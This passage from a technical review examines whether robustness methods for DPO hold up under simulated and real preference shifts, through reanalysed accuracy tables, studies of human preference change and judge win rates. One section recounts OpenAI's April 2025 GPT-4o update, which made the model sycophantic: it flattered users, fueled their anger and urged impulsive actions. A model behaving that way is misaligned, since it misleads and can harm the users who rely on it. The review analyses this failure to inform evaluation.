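| Qwen | Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.65 | 82.75 | 82.24 | 81.27 |
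| Qwen | WDPO | 84.87 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 |
| Qwen | TPO | 86.95 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 |
| Llama | DPO | 88.75 | 88.23 | 87.81 | 86.91 | 87.44 |
| Llama | Dr. DPO | 84.16 | 84.65 | 83.73 | 82.87 | 85.51 |
| Llama | WDPO | 87.53 | 87.24 | 87.78 | 85.28 | 86.71 |
| Llama | TPO | 90.57 | 89.11 | 89.14 | 88.25 | 88.31 |

TPO has the highest average accuracy in every column. How the older methods compare depends on the base model. WDPO beats DPO on Qwen under all four shifts, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but trails it on Llama in every column.

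Jian and Yang also rank seven methods on ten measures, the average and worst-group accuracy on each test set. WDPO ranks better than DPO on Qwen, with an average rank of 3.20 against 5.30, but worse on Llama, with 5.80 against 4.15. Dr. DPO came last on all ten measures on Llama, for an average rank of 7.00. Whether WDPO appears more robust than DPO therefore depends on which of the two models is tested.

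The two older methods, WDPO and Dr. DPO, also do worse than DPO on the unshifted test. This is odd, because WDPO with no penalty is DPO, and Dr. DPO approaches DPO as its temperature rises. Jian and Yang's search for settings rewarded unshifted accuracy, so it should have found settings that made both methods about as accurate as DPO. The ranges they tried probably didn't include settings close enough to DPO, so some of the shortfall may come from tuning.

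### Gains on Qwen, none on Llama

The robustness gain equals the number of points that DPO loses to the shift minus the number that the robust method loses. Jian and Yang also ran DPO and TPO on larger models from both families, so for the preference shift there are six gains:

| Base model | Method | DPO's loss | Method's loss | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | WDPO | 3.94 | 0.86 | 3.08 |
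| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TPO | 3.94 | 1.51 | 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TPO | 4.63 | −0.45 | 5.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WDPO | 1.84 | 2.25 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | TPO | 1.84 | 2.32 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TPO | 2.50 | 3.19 | −0.69 |

Whether robust methods improve on DPO depends on the model family, not model size. DPO loses less performance on Llama, so a robust method has less to recover, but that doesn't explain why robust methods do slightly worse than DPO there.

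The Llama-3.2-3B results show why the subtraction matters. Jian and Yang report that TPO improves average accuracy under shift most on this model, where it leads DPO by an average of 5.24 points over the four shifted tests. It also leads by 5.31 points on the unshifted test, so TPO trains a much better model here, but its average lead under shift includes no gain in robustness.

The gain can also make a weak method look better than it is. On Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO has a positive gain under all four shifts, up to 2.66 points under the combined shift. This is because it starts 4.59 points behind DPO and the gap narrows, but it still has the lowest accuracy in every setting.

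The reported spreads are standard deviations over the three seeds. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they are 0.32 and 0.49 for DPO on the unshifted and preference tests, 0.29 and 0.65 for WDPO, and 0.70 and 1.13 for TPO. Dividing each by $\sqrt3$ and combining them as independent errors gives a standard error of 0.53 for WDPO's gain of 3.08 and 0.84 for TPO's gain of 2.43. Variation between training runs would not easily produce gains this large. On Llama, WDPO's gain of −0.41 has a standard error of 0.82, so it is compatible with zero, and TPO's gain is hardly larger.

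These errors don't include uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, because every seed uses the same pairs. The worst-group scores suggest how many pairs there are. On the unshifted Qwen test, DPO and two of the single-component versions of TPO score 77.78%, 77.27% and 78.28% in their worst cluster. These scores match 154, 153 and 155 correct answers out of 198, or 66 pairs in each of three runs, and the reported spreads also fit that number. The scores under the group shift fit clusters of 109 pairs, or about 650 pairs in all. An accuracy of 83% on 650 pairs has a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparing methods on the same pairs cancels some of this error, but a gain combines results from two test sets and could easily be off by a point or more.

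DPO's unshifted accuracy of 86.87% on Qwen2.5-0.5B deserves particular suspicion. Every gain for this model uses that score to calculate DPO's loss, so if luck raised it, every gain is too high by the same amount. All 24 gains, from six methods and four shifts, are positive. Even Dr. DPO gains between 0.7 and 1.9 points, although its reweighting raises the model's confidence, whereas TPO's penalty lowers it. DPO may have fit the training distribution more closely than any variant, but a lucky baseline would produce the same pattern. A second unshifted test set would distinguish the two explanations.

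Worst-group accuracy gives the opposite result. Under the preference shift on Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO's gain on this measure is −3.05 points and TPO's is −3.16. DPO's accuracy on its worst cluster is low on the unshifted test and no lower under the shift (77.78% and 78.16%), while the robust methods start much higher and fall. DPO's unshifted figure comes from 66 pairs and has a standard error of about 5 points, so this is weak evidence of harm. But it is hard to claim that either method improves robustness when the gain is positive on one measure and negative on the other.

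### The test shifts are larger than the radii

TPO gives each kind of shift its own radius, so it is possible to check whether the test distributions lie inside the ambiguity sets. For the clusters, the distance is total variation. Only the two largest clusters shrink when the shares become equal, so the distance is the sum of what they lose:

$$\left(0.40-\tfrac16\right)+\left(0.25-\tfrac16\right)=0.317.$$

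Jian and Yang searched group radii only up to 0.2, so the equal mixture lies outside every ambiguity set they tried for the group component. That radius reaches 63% of the way to the equal mixture, giving shares of about 25, 20, 16, 14, 13 and 12%.

TPO might still help. If one small cluster has by far the highest loss, training with a radius of 0.2 can raise that cluster's share from 3% to 23%, which is more than its share in the equal mixture. But the worst-case guarantee no longer covers the test mixture.

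The preference shift is also larger than the tested radii cover. The preference radius caps the share of labels that can flip on any one pair, and the largest value searched was again 0.2. In this benchmark the score fully determines the label, so the shift flips every label on a contested pair, which would require a radius of 1. Preference accuracy also depends only on which answer the model favors, and a margin penalty never changes that.

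The largest radius for the prompts was 0.01, so the algorithm limits the total change in a prompt's embeddings to a length of $\sqrt{2\times0.01}=0.14$. Whether a synonym lies that close to the original word depends on the model's embedding table. Both base models' tables are public, so this would be easy to check.

If the components worked as intended, each would gain most under its own shift. These are the robustness gains on Qwen2.5-0.5B:

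| Version of TPO | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group component only | 3.13 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Prompt component only | 1.98 | 2.46 | 3.03 |
| Preference component only | 2.20 | 2.36 | 1.58 |
| All three | 2.73 | 2.22 | 2.43 |

The group component does best under the group shift, even though the test mixture is outside the range it covers. Under the prompt shift, all versions perform about equally. Under the preference shift, the component designed for it gains about half as much as the prompt component. This result fits the argument about margins and suggests that perturbing the embeddings guards against overfitting in general. Jian and Yang draw a more favorable conclusion, that the three components complement each other, and full TPO does have the best accuracy in nearly every column.

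### Why reversing the weights costs so little

Moving $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.8 swaps the weights on fear and anger. DPO loses only 3.9 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.8 on Llama-3.2-1B, even though the swap sounds like a reversal of preferences.

The selection of pairs explains much of this. Suppose a text is purely fearful, purely angry or neither:

| Text | Score at $\alpha=0.2$ | Score at $\alpha=0.8$ |
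|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Angry | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Fear and anger swap ranks between the two weights, but both still rank above continuations with neither emotion. The lowest-scoring of eight continuations will therefore usually have neither. If half of all continuations have neither emotion, the chance that all eight express fear or anger is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. Nearly every pair then compares an emotional text with a neutral one, and such a pair has the same label at both weights.

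Training even teaches the model to prefer anger. When none of the eight continuations is fearful, the angriest one ranks highest. Its anger score needs to be only 0.1 higher than the other text's, because that gives it a lead of $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, the minimum for keeping the pair.

More generally, by the threshold formula from the earlier emotion test, a pair is contested here only if one text scores higher on fear and the other on anger, and neither difference is more than four times the other. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, 34% of random pairs would meet this condition, but only about 15% of pairs made from the best and worst of eight texts would. Choosing extreme pairs therefore removes more than half of the disagreement the shift was meant to create.

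The accuracies suggest that the real share is lower still. If the shift only relabels existing pairs, a share $c$ of them is contested, and the model agrees with the training preference on a share $a_c$ of those, then its accuracy falls by

$$c\,(2a_c-1).$$

If $a_c$ equals DPO's overall unshifted accuracy, the observed losses imply that 5.3% of pairs are contested on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.4% on Llama-3.2-1B. Contested pairs may be harder than the rest, which would make $a_c$ lower. At $a_c=65\%$, the shares would be 13% and 6%.

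This calculation assumes that Jian and Yang kept the test pairs and changed only their labels. They describe how they picked the best and worst continuations for the training pairs, but for the preference test they specify only the new $\alpha$. They might instead have picked a new best and worst at $\alpha=0.8$. The continuations would then change along with the preferences, and a model could score lower or higher because the new pairs are harder or easier.

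One result suggests that the shift introduces new pairs rather than relabeling existing ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, TPO's accuracy rises from 79.69% to 80.14% when $\alpha$ moves to 0.8. With relabeled pairs, this could happen only if $a_c$ were below 50%, meaning that TPO ranked most contested pairs against the preferences it was trained on. That would be strange for a trained model, whereas a slightly easier set of new pairs would be an ordinary explanation. Jian and Yang's code would settle the question, but they have not released it.

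On three of the four base models, DPO does better under the combined shift, which applies all three changes at once, than under the preference shift alone. On Qwen2.5-3B, it scores 76.92% under the combined shift and 73.97% under the preference shift. Adding two more shifts should not normally make the task easier, so the pairs in the different test sets may not be equally hard.

### Clusters and synonyms beside real prompts

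Jian and Yang's clusters are groups of texts, all labeled by the same scoring formula. Equalizing the clusters' shares changes how often each kind of prompt and answer occurs but not the preference on any pair, so it is not a preference shift by the definitions used here. It is closer to a change in what people write about and has little in common with adding annotators from another country.

Such changes do happen. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, which groups texts by their embeddings and measures how closely the group frequencies match. A score near 1 means that two sets are almost alike. Randomly drawn sets averaged 0.96, while sets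 from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different types of user 0.61, and those from different places 0.05.

MAUVE detects differences such as a change in cluster shares, so the group shift reasonably imitates one part of real change, but it leaves out new kinds of prompt. In one of Seegmiller and Preum's examples, an early user asks for sentences with the word "impartial", and a later one sets up a detailed template for writing image prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. All six clusters in the benchmark consist of short messages about feelings, cut off after four tokens.

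The synonym test is further from real use. Jian and Yang replace at most one word per prompt, and only if it is feel, happy, sad, angry, afraid or love. For such a slight change, DPO's accuracy falls surprisingly far on Qwen2.5-0.5B, by 3.7 points, which is nearly as much as when the weights on fear and anger are swapped. It falls by 0.9 points on Llama-3.2-1B and rises by 1.0 on Llama-3.2-3B. Either the smallest model is unusually sensitive to wording, or its unshifted score was high by chance, as the uniformly positive gains also suggest.

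Seegmiller and Preum measured how much shifts in prompts hurt performance as well as how far apart the prompts were, but their models were trained to imitate stored answers, without preference training. They trained one model on prompts from the test population and another on prompts from elsewhere, and GPT-4o compared the answers. When the two sets of prompts came from different periods, the outside model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When they came from different types of user, it lost 88% and won 2%, even though the sets were slightly more alike by MAUVE than those from different periods. Heavy users often reused the same template, so the model trained on their prompts may have seen near-copies of the test questions. A MAUVE score for the benchmark's original and altered prompts would allow the synonym test to be compared with the changes in WildChat, but these results suggest that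 the score alone wouldn't predict how much accuracy a model loses.

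## How simulated shifts compare with changes measured among people

The WildChat figures show how real prompts change but not how preferences do. Other researchers have measured preferences directly, by asking people the same question more than once or by comparing the choices of different groups. Few of them had robust DPO in mind, but their results give some idea of the size and direction of real changes.

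### Asking the same people again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the questions were repeated twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order to keep participants from remembering them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

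On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Flip tests typically use rates from 10% to 40%, so their lower rates are roughly realistic. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more divided. But a uniform flip rate misses this pattern, because it also reverses labels on pairs that hardly anyone would get wrong. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the pattern without any added flips, because two options with nearly equal rewards produce nearly random choices.

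An inconsistent answer need not mean a changed preference. Suppose a person picks the first patient with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in a later one. Two answers from different sessions disagree more often than two answers from the same session, on average, by

$$\big[p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\big]-\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

Someone whose probability of choosing an option falls from 90% to 70% contradicts themselves 34% of the time between sessions and 30% of the time within them, so even this substantial change of mind adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement. The study's data allow this comparison because every repeated question appeared twice per session, but the range of 6% to 20% combines both kinds of disagreement.

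Some separate evidence points to real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between a person's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). In the least stable group, the importance of the eight features also varied a lot between sessions. Estimation error must explain part of this variation, because each model was fitted to only 60 choices.

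This change in how much each feature matters is the closest human counterpart to changing the mixing weight $\alpha$. But a new $\alpha$ shifts everyone's preferences in the same direction. If instead one person starts to care more about waiting time and another less, the average preference may not change, and a model trained for everyone would face little shift.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict the choices. One model, which adapts DPO to this task, had an error rate 0.16 higher for the 153 people with the least stable answers and decision models than for the 147 with the most stable ones. The difference was 0.05 for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, although that model did worse for all groups.

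The DPO-like model learned from 80% of a person's choices and predicted the other 20%, so the 0.16 includes the ordinary difficulty of predicting someone inconsistent. If a person departs from their usual answer a fifth of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer can be right at most 80% of the time. The 0.16 therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of preferences changing after training.

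In a second test, Keswani and colleagues isolated the effect of time by training the model on one session and testing it on later ones. In the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was significant for three of the four training sessions and nearly significant for the fourth ($p=0.06$). It was smaller in the other groups. Preferences learned from some people thus began to go out of date within two weeks, though these were laypeople making unfamiliar decisions, and preferences about chatbot answers may be more stable.

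### What annotators disagree about

Annotators also disagree with one another, often for good reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

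They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. A disagreement can have more than one cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear prompt, which the answers interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
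| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, which were common mainly in MultiPref. The percentages are rough because the team developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more. Even so, errors clearly cause only a minority of the disagreements, and style matters a great deal.

Counting disagreements would not have revealed this. Suppose four annotators have the same preference but each picks the wrong answer by accident with probability $\varepsilon$. They fail to agree with probability

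$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^4-\varepsilon^4,$$

which is 40% at $\varepsilon=0.12$. Ignoring ties and slight preferences, random mistakes at a rate of 12% would therefore split about as many panels as MultiPref's annotators did. But random mistakes favor short and long answers equally. If many of the dissenting labels come from people who like short answers, a population with more such people would reverse those preferences together.

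Varying how often the longer response wins therefore simulates this kind of disagreement more realistically than flipping labels at random at a uniform rate. Fisch and colleagues did this with training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time.

Many simulations also start from data with disagreement already removed. HelpSteer2's original public release excludes samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. Reward models, which supply the labels in several of the experiments above, can hide disagreement too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested an earlier Skywork reward model on MultiPref. The model gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie. Labels from such a model therefore simulate people who are fairly sure which answer is better, even for pairs that real people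 consider tied.

### How much groups of people differ

Most of the evidence on populations comes from ranking language models by people's votes. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for Prolific, used the company's platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

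Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move one past several others.

Language appears to matter much more, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. The votes came from Arena, a website where people compare two answers to their own prompts. The top five models overall moved 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for individual language families. Grok-4 came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic.

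Some of this movement must be noise. A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking, or about two comparisons per model. Moondra and colleagues also tested each ranking's predictions on the same votes they had fitted it to, which favors small groups.

They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same two models offsets each one. A 64 to 36 split is enough to produce this figure, since 36 votes on each side offset each other, so it need not indicate deep conflict. People with identical tastes would produce even more canceling if the two models were equally good.

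*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the language differences are real. Using votes from the same website, the researchers looked for a mixture of models that would serve every language group well, instead of the best model on average. As they gave more weight to the worst case, the lowest group's win rate improved on held-out votes, which would not happen if the differences were pure noise.

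They also calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, prefer different models from the same pair. For the five most contested pairs, the groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time, usually because English and non-English prompts gave opposite results. These pairs are extreme cases, so their rates of disagreement are not typical.

Neither study isolates a preference shift, because people who write in Polish may ask different questions, and a model may write worse Polish than English.

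Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who released Community Alignment, came closer in a separate survey. They showed the same prompts and answers, in translation, to nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. Three of the four answers to each prompt expressed contrasting values, for example traditional, secular and a balance of the two. People's choices varied widely in every country. Average scores clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly toward each combination of values.

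This suggests that holding out a country's data may be a milder test than it sounds. Many Indian participants scored similarly to some participants in France or Brazil, so a model trained without the Indian data has still learned from people like them. Holding out everyone who prefers traditional answers, whatever their country, would produce a larger shift.

Group differences can also be small. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared models on marketing ideas. Americans favored OpenAI's o3, while British and Australian participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. But the gap between the best and worst models was usually less than 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and at a gap of 0.3 the best model beats the worst 57% of the time. The ranking of models did not change significantly with age or gender. Petrova and colleagues' different result for age suggests that group differences depend on the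 task as well as the population.

Asking language models to play members of each group would be cheaper than surveying people, but the models can get even the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that simulated survey respondents' answers differed from real people's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points, no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini at 30. No model got the direction of demographic differences right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons.

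### Why relabeled pairs rarely represent a change of values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) selected pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF related to 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the stance of each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. This makes it hard to simulate a population with different values by relabeling these datasets.

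A simple model shows why this matters. Let $s$ be an answer's stance on immigration and $t$ its style, and suppose a population's reward is $as+bt$. The first answer's lead over the second is then

$$a\,\Delta s+b\,\Delta t,$$

where $\Delta s$ and $\Delta t$ are the differences in stance and style. If $\Delta s=0$, the lead doesn't depend on $a$. Supporters and opponents of immigration then choose the same answer, and no relabeling of that pair can express what divides them.

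When the stances differ slightly, a change of values has a slight effect. If $\Delta s$ and $\Delta t$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$, reversing the sign of $a$ changes the preferred answer in a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{|a|\,\sigma_s}{|b|\,\sigma_t}\right).$$

A complete reversal of values changes only 6% of the labels if stance contributes a tenth as much as style to the differences in reward, and half of them if the two contribute equally. Swapping every label in the first case would not solve the problem, because the model would mostly learn to write in the style people had rejected.

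Bhatia and colleagues found that training with DPO on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supporting, neutral or opposing stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by at most 0.13. They then generated new pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO raised a 3B Llama model's probability of supporting abortion by 0.84 when the supporting answers were labeled as preferred, and raised its probability of opposing abortion by 0.90 when the labels were reversed.

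Community Alignment found the same contrast. Its models could not learn traditional or secular values from PRISM's ordinary answers. When they were trained on answers that were deliberately varied in values, their win rates against the original model rose to roughly 70% to 90%.

Relabeling can therefore simulate a change in values only if the answers being compared express different values. In the two standard datasets, it is better suited to simulating changes in style, which is still useful because annotators often disagree about length and format. However, Bhatia and colleagues' measure covers only stances on public issues, and some HH-RLHF pairs may differ in other values, such as whether to help with a risky request.

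### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed what GPT-4o was rewarded for and then misread the users' response. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

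The formula for a contested pair shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward but trails by 4 points on user ratings. If user ratings have weight $w$, the honest answer's overall lead is

$$(1-w)-4w=1-5w.$$

At $w=0.1$, the honest answer leads by 0.5. Two changes that each add 0.06 raise the weight to 0.22, which puts the flattering answer ahead. Either change alone would have left the honest answer ahead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

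OpenAI's tests before release did not expose the update's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

The user trial and the thumbs ratings both measured whether people liked an answer at the time, so agreement between them was weak evidence that the update was good for users. Tests that use ArmoRM to supply the training labels and also to grade the results have a similar weakness. Robustness to a change in the mix of users would not have helped much either, because the flaw was in what the ratings measured. (OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, not DPO, but DPO would learn the same bias from preferences based on those ratings.)

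In the same account, OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. OpenAI gives no figures, so this is much weaker evidence than the WildChat measurements. But a change in the mix of requests can affect how often a model responds badly, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a model gives harmful flattery in 2% of ordinary conversations and 20% of those about personal problems. If conversations about personal problems grow from 5% to 20% of the total, the overall rate of harmful flattery rises from 2.9% to 5.6%.

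OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can suit every preference.

### The precedent from image classification

Image classification researchers faced the same question about simulated shifts several years earlier. They had developed methods that coped with artificial changes to pictures, such as added noise or simulated weather. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether these methods also helped with changes that arise naturally between datasets. Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, robustness to artificial shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones, and most techniques gave no robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which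 helped in several cases but fell far short of closing the performance gap.

*The Many Faces of Robustness*, another 2020 paper, found that the answer depends on the kind of shift. Some methods consistently helped with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with other shifts, such as geographic changes. No method consistently improved robustness to all the shifts.

Later evidence is mixed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested models on both controlled and real-world shifts. Starting from a pre-trained model raised average accuracy on both, from 57% to 81% on the controlled datasets and from 51% to 67% on the real ones. So at least one remedy that worked under artificial shifts also worked under natural ones. But the ranking of the four pre-trained architectures did not carry over:

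| Pre-trained architecture | Controlled shifts | Real-world shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| ResNet50 | 82.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet101 | 80.0 | 67.5 |
| ViT | 78.5 | 70.9 |

Of the four architectures, the vision transformer (ViT) had the lowest accuracy under controlled shifts and the highest under real ones. Anyone choosing among them by the controlled test would have rejected the one that did best under real shifts, but four architectures are too few to establish a general rule.

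The comparison with preferences is imperfect because a preference shift changes the correct label, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when the weather changes. Taori and colleagues' result therefore applies most directly to prompt shifts, where it gives good reason to doubt that robustness to synonyms implies robustness to new kinds of request. For preference shifts, it suggests only that robustness to simulated shifts may not carry over to real ones.

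Sahu and Wells come closest to a similar check for robust DPO, because they tested the same methods on the emotion task and on HH-RLHF. The robust versions of REBEL did best on both, but that may be because they train better models. Ordinary REBEL was less consistent. It declined along with DPO on the emotion task but did about as well as WDPO and KLDPO on HH-RLHF.

### What a controlled shift can establish

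An unrealistic simulation can still refute a claim. Suppose a method is claimed to work well for any mixture of annotator groups within a total variation distance of 0.2 from the training mixture, a range called the ambiguity set. If it fails at a distance of 0.1 by more than sampling error can explain, something is wrong with the theory, its assumptions or the approximations in the code. A test on real users can't refute the claim in this way, because nobody knows whether a new population lies inside the ambiguity set. The simulated shift must also lie inside the set, and several of Jian and Yang's shifts do not.

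Simulations also show how a method works. Luo and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong and could check whether each method corrected those labels or others. Keswani and colleagues could only infer which changed answers were noise.

Simulation also lets researchers control the size of the shift. *Control+Shift* (2024) generated image datasets with shifts of increasing intensity and found that performance declined steadily, even when people could hardly see the change. It also found that adding training data stopped improving robustness beyond a certain point. Taori and colleagues did find a benefit from larger and more diverse datasets, but it may have come from the diversity. A graded experiment can test the effects of dataset size and diversity separately.

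*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, compares models in a way that tests of robust DPO could copy. It scores each model against a simple baseline, to identify models whose performance drops little only because it was already poor. It also scores each model against the same kind of model trained without the controlled shift, to measure how much the shift reduced performance.

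Experimenters could make preference simulations more realistic, without giving up this control, by basing them on measurements from people. For example, they could flip labels mostly on close pairs, at the rates Keswani and colleagues observed, or vary the share of people who like short answers. The table compares the existing simulations with the most similar changes that researchers have measured or companies have reported.

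| Simulation | What changes | Size | Direction | Nearest real counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on fear and anger | Label probability | Weight on anger from 0.1 to as much as 1, or from 0.2 to 0.8 | The same for everyone | People giving new weight to patients' features, each in their own way |
| Quality scores left out of training | Standard for grading | Small if the scores are closely correlated | Toward whatever the new scores reward | Disagreement about length, format and technical depth |
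| Shares of annotator groups | Mix of known groups | Up to 100% from one group | Toward the group with the worst results | A change in users' age, country or language |
| Random held-out annotators | The individuals | No shift expected on average | None | New users from the same population |
| Random label flips | Training labels | Usually 10% to 40% of pairs | Toward 50% on every pair | Inconsistent answers, 6% to 20% of the time and mostly on hard questions |
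| Flips of the clearest pairs | Training labels | 10% to 40% of pairs | Against the strongest preferences | Deliberate poisoning |
| Sets skewed by length | Choice of training pairs | Longer answer wins 20% to 80% of the time | Toward short or long answers | Length, a factor in about 40% of disagreements |
| Synonyms | Wording of prompts | At most one word | None in particular | Minor rewording, far less than the changes in WildChat |
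| Equal cluster shares | Mix of prompts and answers | 32% of the probability moves | Toward rare kinds of text | More requests for personal advice |
| A different dataset | Prompts, answers and labels | Unknown | Unknown | New users with new kinds of request |

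## Whether judge win rates can detect a gain in robustness

Even with a realistic simulated shift, an experiment needs a measure that can distinguish a robust method from an ordinary one. Many papers rely on judge win rates. Judges are inexpensive to run and can grade any text, but the gains in robustness are often only a few points, and a judge's choices may not match those of the people whose preferences have shifted.

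### DPO-PRO under two graders

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) graded the same models with both a reward model and a judge. Their method, DPO-PRO, puts its ambiguity set around the label probability alone. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback and treated the reward model Eurus-7B as the true population. They randomly flipped the training labels using the formula from the earlier flip tests.

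The paper's $\alpha$ is the flip rate, $\varepsilon$. Its "low noise" setting of 0.3 flips 30% of the labels, and its "high noise" setting of 0.6 flips 60%. Flipping multiplies each preference's distance from one half by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.4 at low noise and −0.2 at high noise. At high noise, the majority preference therefore reverses on every pair and its margin shrinks to a fifth, which leaves every pair close to evenly split. For example, support for an answer that 80% of people prefer falls to 44%. This is more like training on people with the opposite tastes than training on careless annotation.

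Each trained model then answered the test prompts, and both graders compared its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Eurus picked the answer with the higher reward. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and saw the two answers in random order. These are the win rates in percent:

| Method | Eurus, no flips | Eurus, 0.3 | Eurus, 0.6 | Judge, no flips | Judge, 0.3 | Judge, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
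| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Without flips, DPO-PRO scores better on Eurus at the two smaller radii, but both baselines beat every version of it under the judge. At a flip rate of 0.3, the baselines do better under both graders. At 0.6, every version of DPO-PRO does better under both. The text of this workshop paper says DPO-PRO leads on the reward model's measures at every noise level, which the paper's table contradicts. Kim and colleagues corrected the description in the later version.

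The graders' scores differ on how much of that last lead is a robustness gain, meaning the lead under the shift minus the lead without it. At the smallest radius, $\rho=0.008$, the gain over DPO is 2.3 points with the judge and −2.5 with Eurus. At $\rho=0.1$, it is 4.4 and 4.9 points. Two of the reward model's win rates, 27.70% and 27.76%, are so close that the test must have had at least about 1,400 prompts. With 2,000 prompts, each gain would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the graders at $\rho=0.008$ could be due to chance.

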